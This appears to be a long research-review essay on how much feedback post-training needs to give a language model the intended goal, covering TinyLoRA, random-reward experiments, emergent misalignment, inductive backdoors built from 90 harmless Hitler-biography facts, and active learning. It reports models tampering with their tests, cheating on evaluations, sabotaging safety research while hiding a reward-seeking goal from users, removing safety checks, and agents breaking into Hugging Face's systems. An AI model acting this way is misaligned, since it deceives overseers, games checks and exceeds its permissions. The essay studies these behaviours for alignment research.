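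These experiments show that 3 million weights are enough, but not how few would do. Morris and colleagues went much lower with a design called TinyLoRA. It starts by factoring each weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, which lists the directions along which the matrix acts in order of strength, and keeps only the strongest two. It then adds

W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ,

where each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can go as low as one for the whole model. U, Σ and V come from the model itself, which is why they don't count as new information.

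With reinforcement learning on GSM8K, training a single number raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 4 points. The 13-number, 26-byte adapter described earlier reached 91%, and one with 120 numbers reached 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this gap to the fact that a written solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the adapter has to store the wording along with the method.

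How impressive this is depends on which of the paper's two baselines is right, 76% or 88.2%. The 88.2% is in its main table, cited from another paper, and the same table lists 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-weight version. If the table is right, the 13 numbers added less than 4 points on GSM8K, and the supervised runs scored lower after training than before.

Results on harder problems are better evidence. In the same table, the pretrained model's average score on six maths benchmarks is 40.3% without further training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full training, so training 13 numbers was enough for about two-thirds of the gain.

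The "Instruct" in the model's name means that it had already been post-trained, so the 26 bytes measure only a final adjustment, much like the 10,000 bits after which the post-trained Olmo models stopped improving. The table also includes a maths model without the Instruct label, which probably had less post-training. Training 196 numbers in that model raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 65.5% to 72.5%, training 392 raised it to 86.0%, and full training raised it to 90.2%.

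Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same score, possibly because their pretraining data included similar problems. Larger models also needed fewer than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues suspect that the weights already contain the knowledge and that training mainly has to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer, which is known to improve maths scores. They caution that this may not hold outside maths.

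### Finding a change costs more than describing it

The 13 numbers fit in 208 bits, but a single training run used up to 90,000 rewards to find them, or more than 400 per bit. The researchers tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each for every adapter size, so the search at each size used up to 1.9 million rewards.

Many of these rewards carried very little information. At a success rate of 91%, a reward carries at most 0.44 bits on average. The training method also compares the model's four answers to each problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all four get the same reward. At that success rate, this happens for at least two-thirds of the problems. The remaining rewards score particular answers and give only indirect information about how to set the 13 numbers.

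But 90,000 rewards is very few compared with the 2²⁰⁸ (about 4 × 10⁶²) ways to set 208 bits. Training doesn't have to try them all, which would be impossible, because it uses the model's structure to calculate which way to move each number to make a given answer more likely. There must also be many settings that work about equally well, and training only has to find one.

A goal with a short description can also still need a lot of feedback, as the odds rule showed. A developer who can write the description may be able to skip the search for it, for example by putting the description in a prompt. But with a goal such as "good for the user", it is hard to check that the model interprets the description as the developer does.

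### Selecting what is there or building something new

Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that on many tasks, a model's scores keep rising as the number of finetuning examples grows. If post-training only selected from what the model learned in pretraining, the scores should stop improving after a few examples. Raghavendra's group and Lambert concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best incomplete.

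Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score has to be part of the claim. Olmo3-32B reaches 72.2% on GSM8K with 4,358 bits but needs 1.2 million for another six points, and even their largest programs hardly improved on that. The last few points may need far more information than all the others combined. Including the target score seems right, and it reconciles the two findings. It also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because the paper sets no threshold for the program length or score at which adaptation counts as superficial. If goals behave like tasks in this respect, a little feedback might give a model roughly the right goal, but getting it exactly right could take much more.

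A more direct test is whether the trained model can do anything that the base model couldn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let both models try each problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning were well ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark, in maths, programming and problems with images. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

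On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, so it might have written them itself. As training went on, first-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these problems at least once, and it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The results were similar in programming, where an answer is much less likely to be right by luck because it has to pass a whole set of tests.

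This is consistent with selection, which can be measured in bits. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a model that solves it every time must diverge from the base model by at least log₂ 256 = 8 bits on that problem. Six training methods all left much to be selected, since each trained model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

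The result has held up in part. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning can lose solutions the base model had. The losses come mainly from problems that the base model seldom solves in one attempt but can solve given many attempts. Training converges on one approach to these problems and drops the rest. Rare but intended behaviour might disappear for the same reason if the feedback seldom rewards it.

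*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the limit is fundamental. Ordinary training gets no signal from problems that the model never solves. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can extend what the base model could do if a curriculum gives the model some structure to help it towards those problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a Qwen maths model trained with correct rewards on freshly generated calculations did better than its best of 16 attempts before training, though a Llama model didn't. Sixteen attempts is a much easier standard to beat than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed.

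Demonstrations from a stronger model can give a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its own model R1, and it solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts per problem (k). They left open whether much larger reinforcement-learning runs would overtake the base model, and the models they tested were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights. It seems fair to say that reinforcement learning at that scale mostly selected among abilities the base model already had, and that this reflected how developers used it rather than a limit on training in general.

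### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a bad reward might be enough to bring it out. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on newer competition problems, and Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

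One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest from memory 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards steadily improved the same Qwen model when it trained on calculations it can't have seen before. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, but this objection is weak because the disputed gains are on MATH-500.

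Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, based on clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than a fixed percentage. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math is to reason in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are. Another proposed explanation is that stronger models write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

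In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that last view with two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from after 5 billion tokens of midtraining. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so neither had fewer wrong answers to learn from. In one set of 16 runs, using answers written by the earlier version, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0% on synthetic maths problems, while the earlier version never finished above 9.5%. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

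Random rewards usually help much less than they did in the best run. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points across those 16 runs, but without the best run, the average was about 0.4 points. This may be why other researchers who tried random rewards on OLMo-2 saw little improvement. When the later version wrote the answers itself, the average gain was 13.7 points and depended much less on a single run.

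Testing 16 trained models and keeping the best one uses up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about correctness, even though the rewards contained none. In this case, that was enough to pick out a model that scored 80.0%. One lucky run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a very useful change can be close enough to a model's current state for random updates to find it.

The prompt matters as well. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction alone can thus bring out the behaviour that random rewards then happen to strengthen.

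How much latent ability rewards could bring out of a model depended on its stage of training. Early in pretraining, OLMo-2 improved little even with correct rewards. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards sometimes produced large gains, but only in midtraining. The model's score beforehand predicted these gains poorly. Two versions that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards. The prior that feedback starts from can therefore change a great deal while the model's score stays the same.

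### Scores and goals

A program can check every answer in these experiments or compare it with a reference. Following instructions is the task closest to conduct, but IFEval only checks rules such as a ban on commas. Even networks that start from random weights can reach 26.6% on it, though they get no more than 1.1% on school maths. They presumably understand nothing and pass some checks by chance, for example when their output happens to contain no commas. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task to avoid confusion with "aligned" in the AI safety sense.

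A harder task with better scoring wouldn't be enough to close the gap, because task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score, whatever goal that program gives the model. Suppose raters score a model's advice, the target is 95%, and two programs reach it. One takes 40 bits and makes the model aim at what is good for the user. The other takes 15 bits and makes it aim at what the rater will approve of. The task complexity is then 15 bits, which is the length of the program with the wrong goal. A low task complexity shows that some short program reaches the score, but the shortest one may well aim at a proxy for the intended goal.

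## Experiments on which concept a model adopts

A model can score high with either of two close concepts. To find out which one it has adopted, researchers can train it on examples that fit both and then test it on cases where the concepts differ. Under the odds rule, the training examples don't change the odds between the two concepts, so the test reveals the prior, at least for that model and pair of concepts.

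### Grammar and games

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to sort sentences into two groups. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", and sentences in the second group had neither feature. A model could succeed by learning the grammatical rule or by looking for "the". The test sentences had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which one it relied on. There were 20 such tasks, which paired each of four grammatical features with each of five superficial ones, such as word order and capital letters.

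The experiment used 13 versions of RoBERTa, an early pretrained model, and took 3,471 training runs. Twelve versions were pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the thirteenth on about 30 billion. When only a grammatical rule fitted the labels, most of the models learned it, so they evidently represented the grammatical features. When both rules fitted, the twelve models with less pretraining mostly adopted the superficial one. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words often adopted the grammatical rule, and it still adopted the superficial one much of the time.

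Warstadt and colleagues also measured how much feedback it took to change a model's preference. They replaced a few of the 10,000 or so training sentences with sentences that only the grammatical rule classified correctly. Models pretrained on a billion words needed somewhere between 10 and 30 of these counterexamples to switch to the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched. More pretraining therefore reduced the feedback required. Most of the models represented the grammatical concepts from early on, but learning to favour them over equally good rivals took much more text.

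Experiments on game-playing agents gave more discouraging results. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play simple video games from pixels, without any rich pretraining. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting more than it could use.

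A third agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

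However, CoinRun is a poor guide to pretrained models. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent had no concept of a coin for the reward to select. A language model has many concepts before post-training starts, so the open question is which of them a small dataset will select.

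### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. These examples fit both the narrow concept "write insecure code" and the broader concept "harm the person you are working for". The trained model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

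Betley and colleagues ran two controls. The first paired the same coding tasks with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Because the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the misalignment. They suggested that the stated purpose made the answers consistent with a well-meaning assistant. The persona selection model would predict the same result, because a request changes what an answer implies about the speaker.

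The misaligned answers covered many topics, but most of the model's answers were ordinary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% of responses to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every bad dataset produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Turner and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was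 enough to cause misalignment, and that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent.

Demonstrations written by another model can pass on its habits, so Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. A grader gave each answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini a single score and rewarded wrong answers. This also produced broad misalignment. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is roughly what the selection view would predict, since single scores produced a broad change that nobody had described to the model.

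These rates are less reliable than they look. A judge model usually scores the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that the rate for identical answers depends substantially on the judge and the threshold. A single rate also can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

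### How far the controls hold

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), some of whom were in the original group, returned to the second control in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they wrapped the same questions in wording that resembled the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

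Nadaf found that stating a purpose for the insecure code didn't make misaligned answers less common in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on insecure code that users had requested, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code they hadn't requested. The first training step did have the expected effect, pushing the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when nobody had asked for the flaws. So the contrast in Betley's experiment is real for GPT-4o, but it may not hold for every model.

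A model can also adopt a concept between the narrow one and the fully general one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. The model then answered general questions normally. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, but none were when the user said the same about a road trip. The ordinary recipes were evidence against "harmful everywhere", but the data fit both "harmful in fish recipes" and "harmful whenever the sea comes up". The model seems to have adopted a concept much like the second.

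In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Asking it to format its answers as Python code raised the rate to 25%. A model can thus follow different concepts in two different circumstances, and a test that covers only one circumstance will miss the concept the model follows in the other.

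### Why the broad change can be easier to learn

Owain Evans, who worked on the experiments with Betley, was interviewed by Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He explained why the model might become generally malicious, even though changing only its behaviour on code would seem to be a smaller change. An assistant that is honest and kind about everything but slips flaws into Python code would be a very strange character that hardly appears in pretraining text, he said, while a generally malicious character is much more familiar. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation, since networks are capable of learning very specific behaviour.

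Suppose the generally malicious character starts out a thousand times as likely as the narrow saboteur. If both would write the insecure code with the same probability, by the odds rule the ratio is still a thousand to one after 6,000 examples, and more examples wouldn't make the change any narrower.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the reason in the training process. They compared the general solution with the narrow one on efficiency and stability, and found the general one much easier to reach, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A solution is more efficient if a smaller change to the weights fits the training data equally well, and more stable if it still fits the data after small disturbances to the weights.

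Both measures, efficiency and stability, give the prior a more physical meaning. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it tends to reach an efficient solution sooner. Stability is related to the quantity d in the formula from singular learning theory, so a solution that tolerates disturbance has a smaller complexity penalty. On this account, the model adopts the general solution, even though that changes its behaviour in more places, because the pretrained network already has most of what the solution needs.

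Zhang and colleagues looked for an alternative to the general solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules. They hoped that one schedule would fit the advice equally well but leave the model better behaved elsewhere, but they found no meaningful alternative. The search covered only one model and one dataset. They also acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution, so a good narrow solution that ordinary training doesn't find could still exist.

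A rival explanation is that finetuning merely wears away earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in a dataset of chemistry answers written by people. Finetuning on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, finetuning on bad advice still made it broadly misaligned.

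### Looking for the selected concept inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the concept with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They built one with 2.1 million features from the model's activity on pretraining text, then checked which features became more active after training on bad advice. One of these was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

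Naming one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits, though training used far more feedback to find it. Besides the toxic persona, the ten most influential features included several connected with sarcasm, and different datasets activated different mixtures of features. The result looks more like a weighted list of existing concepts, as Wentworth imagined for human values, than a single concept.

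Nadaf identified a similar structure before any bad training took place. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

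This is strong evidence that the model already contained the pattern that training came to use. But removing the pattern also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment didn't produce a narrowly misaligned model. The model had also already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern came from pretraining.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took the direction that represented honesty in the original model and amplified it in the misaligned one. Its honesty score rose to 79.4%, higher than before the training on risky advice. The misaligned model evidently still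 had a usable concept of honesty, but that concept had less influence on its answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before training, they measured how close 822 ordinary prompts lay to the training data in the model's internal activity. After training, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead used a prompt to make a model play an evil character, distance made no difference. If training simply switched the model to such a character, distance should have made no difference after training either.

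Li and colleagues also question whether misalignment has one general direction. In an Olmo model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced similar directions (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one produced by insecure code (−0.04). Putting the same content into code instead of conversational advice roughly halved the rate of misalignment.

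These findings are strong evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but much less so against a weaker version of the selection view, in which training strengthens a broad disposition most in situations that resemble the training data. The experiment with poisoned fish recipes shows the same pattern.

### Ninety harmless facts

The bad advice and insecure code were visibly bad, but in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues used training data that contained no bad behaviour. They wrote 90 questions about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, and gave answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography but didn't name him or concern politics. Every question also asked for an unusual answer format. They mixed these 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones and finetuned GPT-4.1 on the whole set.

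The trained model normally behaved like ChatGPT. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's identity and expressed his political views, although none of the training examples included those views. Dubiński and colleagues later trained models on the same data and found that, in this format, they said their name was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard test questions. Evans told Qureshi that similar datasets also worked for American presidents, including early ones who appear far less often in pretraining text.

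Ninety examples are enough because the model already knows the biography. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, so picking out one of them takes log₂ 100,000,000,000 ≈ 36.5 bits, or about 0.4 bits per answer. Many people like Wagner, so that answer provides little information by itself, but the model can combine it with the other 89.

The inference is reasonable, because the answers do describe Hitler. But a developer who checked the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The 90 answers fit both "someone with these tastes" and "Hitler", and the concept "Hitler" includes much that the data never mention.

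### How good conduct might spread

Supporters of the selection view can point out that ninety examples selected a detailed character and single scores produced a broad disposition, which is roughly what they say a small amount of feedback can do. Critics can reply that the concept the model adopted went well beyond what the examples showed, and that even the researchers who discovered the effect hadn't predicted it. Both readings seem right to me. But we can't tell from these experiments how often ordinary post-training goes wrong in this way, because researchers designed most of the datasets to produce a surprising result.

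The hopeful reading is that good conduct spreads just as widely. If a model's concepts of bad code, bad medical advice and cruelty are connected, then its concepts of careful code, sound advice and kindness may be connected too, and a modest number of good examples could improve its conduct everywhere. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect this if somebody trained a misaligned model on ethical behaviour in one narrow field. (Further training on good examples can indeed reverse emergent misalignment, though how lastingly is a separate matter.)

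He sees two reasons why this would help developers less than it seems. First, there are many ways to be bad, and a dataset that selects any of them produces misalignment. Second, developers want something much more specific. Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, for example, runs to about 100 pages. Selecting some malicious character may therefore take far fewer bits than selecting the assistant the developer wants.

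The other reason is that a model has to behave well much more than 80% of the time to count as a success, whereas giving malicious answers 20% of the time is enough to make it a striking case of emergent misalignment. Evans says that with a billion users a month, even one seriously misaligned response in a thousand could do a lot of harm. Broad generalisation might therefore make a model behave well in most cases and still leave most of the work of post-training to do.

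### Whether human values have few dimensions

Some people draw a larger conclusion, that human values are simpler than Yudkowsky thought. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people's motives must pass through a small number of channels, or nobody could learn them from examples. It uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning someone's goals from demonstrations. If the goals depend on k features of a situation, a sufficient number of demonstrations is

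m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where ε is the error that the learner may make, δ is the chance of failing to stay within it, and γ is closer to 1 the further ahead the person plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and a thousand features about 21 billion.

The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but fewer may be enough, so it can't support the post's conclusion that people could never supply enough if values had a thousand features. The formula also assumes that the learner knows from the start which features might matter, and a language model would have to get that knowledge from pretraining.

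One commenter offered emergent misalignment as further evidence. Models seem to have a concept of general evil that covers insecure code, false medical advice and praise for Hitler, and one or a few directions in their internal activity often control it. Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant". Such a direction works only in a model that already knows what elephants are, so sending an alien a single 16-bit number would not explain elephants to it.

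The first commenter largely accepted this and said that the model's conception of goodness must lie in the weights that the direction activates. The model's size still limits how much information that conception can contain. A model with 8 billion weights of 8 bits each fits in 8 gigabytes, and those weights also encode a great deal besides goodness. The commenter guessed that fewer than ten independent directions would account for most of how people judge actions.

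The elephant objection seems right, and it matches the distinction between the two description lengths. A single direction that controls misalignment is evidence that K(goal | model) is small, but hardly any evidence about K(goal). One axis from good to bad also doesn't help much to distinguish close concepts. "Good for the user" and "approved by the rater" would both lie near the good end, and the difference between them might lie along a direction that explains very little of the variation.

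### The task and the score

In reinforcement learning, a pair of close concepts occurs naturally, because "do the task" and "get a high score" are close whenever the scorer is good. Wang and colleagues studied a model in the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests for its own code because a weak grader didn't notice. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. The same model trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

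Neither version gave any misaligned answers on the main test, so cheating hadn't made the model generally malicious. But the version that cheated was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective. Evans described a more serious case to Qureshi, in which a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks later tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. Such a model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to maximize reward, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

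Current models also cheat when nobody is trying to make them. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in tests of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR didn't regard the resulting figures as robust.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

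Neither case shows that these models have a settled goal, such as getting high scores. GPT-5.6 Sol may have cheated because it aims for a high score wherever there is one, or because it picked up a habit that raises its score in tests with automatic checkers and has little effect on its behaviour elsewhere. The experiments with poisoned recipes and Python formatting show how much a model's behaviour can depend on such cues. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in many situations, including some with no score.

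The Hugging Face case is even more ambiguous, because information about a scorer is useful for many purposes. An agent that cared only about its score would want it, and so would one that hoped to avoid retraining by passing the test. An agent that was honestly trying to do what the test's designers wanted, but was unsure what that was, might also look for it.

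## How feedback can separate close concepts

By the odds rule, feedback can separate two close concepts, such as "do the task" and "get a high score", only if the concepts disagree on it. A developer can choose cases on which they disagree, ask for answers that contain more than a verdict, or shift the prior. Inspecting the feedback before training on it also helps because it may reveal a rival concept, and a developer can't look for cases that rule out a concept they don't know about.

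### Choosing the cases

In the earlier example, the concepts disagreed on one in 1,000 comparisons, so getting 10 bits took about 3,900 comparisons, and only about four of them helped separate the concepts. A developer who could find those four in advance would avoid nearly all the labelling.

In active learning, the model helps pick the cases that people label. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, so bird type and background type were close concepts. The researchers finetuned an image network on a few labelled pictures, requested labels for the pictures it was least confident about, retrained it and repeated these steps.

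When a pretrained network chose which pictures were to be labelled, it picked mismatched ones, such as a landbird over water, far more often than chance would. It needed only a fifth as many labels to match the accuracy of random labelling. With the same number of labels, it was 11 points more accurate than random labelling overall and about 25 points more accurate on mismatched pictures. Only one training picture in 20 was mismatched, so perfect selection could have cut the labels needed to tell bird from background by a factor of up to 20. On three other datasets, random labelling needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as the network did.

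Networks that started from random weights did no better when they chose their own cases, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained networks' representations made birds and backgrounds much easier to tell apart. A network presumably has to represent both concepts to some degree before it can pick out pictures in which they conflict. If so, pretraining also saves feedback by helping the model find the cases where feedback is useful.

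*Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) reports that using a pretrained network made an older selection method worse on a standard set of small images, which seems to conflict with this. But the pretrained network only picked the images, and a different network then learned from them from scratch. The two networks may be uncertain about different images, so an image that would be informative for one may not be for the other.

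*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to preference tuning at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights wrote 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. For each pair, a reward model with 100 different sets of final layers then made 100 estimates of the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. The researchers took the pair whose estimates had the largest variance and asked which answer the rater preferred.

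Variance measures how much the estimates disagree, not how uncertain each one is. If all 100 estimates are 50%, the variance is zero, and the verdict provides no information about which estimate is right. If half are 90% and the other half are 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the verdict provides 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about which half is right. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

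With fewer than 20,000 verdicts, this method matched conventional preference tuning on 200,000. The paper also reports a thousandfold reduction, but only by extrapolating to a million verdicts. Choosing which cases to judge explains only part of the tenfold reduction. The new method also updated the model after every 64 prompts, so later verdicts were on better answers, while the conventional version collected all its verdicts on answers from the initial model.

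The feedback came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same reward model determined how often the finished model beat the original. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to produce answers this reward model scores highly from much less feedback. It can't show whether the model learned to give good answers, because a bad answer still counted as a win if the reward model scored it higher.

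The method can also miss a difference between two concepts. If all 100 estimates track the rater's approval, they will agree that a flattering answer wins, and nobody will ask the rater about it. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), a related method did worse on a simulated running task, where its estimates were less reliable. Asghari and colleagues also selected only among answers and left the choice of prompts to future work. Comparing answers can't show what the model would do with a chance to seize power unless some prompt offers it one.

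The most serious problem is that somebody has to judge the cases where "good for the user" and "approved by the rater" disagree, which are exactly the cases a typical rater gets wrong. If a developer sends those cases to typical raters, each verdict moves the odds about 2.5 bits towards approval, and four verdicts cancel a 10-bit lead for the intended concept. Random sampling would turn up such a case once in 1,000 comparisons, but active selection would supply one after another, which increases both the benefit of good judges and the harm done by bad ones. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as answers grow more complex. They suggest that a person could check an AI system's argument for preferring one answer, which may be easier than comparing the two answers unaided.

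### Explaining the verdict

People who reject an answer can often say why, but a score leaves the reason out. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses that both score 0.8, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos.

A rater's reason can separate two concepts that predict the same verdict. Suppose a rater compares two pieces of legal advice and prefers the one that is both better written and more accurate. "Good for the user" and "approved by the rater" both predict this verdict, so it doesn't help distinguish them. But suppose the rater adds that the other answer cites a court case that doesn't exist. If that remark is 100 times as likely from someone who judges by what is good for the user as from someone who only skims, it contributes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits in favor of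 "good for the user". The concepts must still predict some part of the feedback differently, but that part doesn't have to be the verdict.

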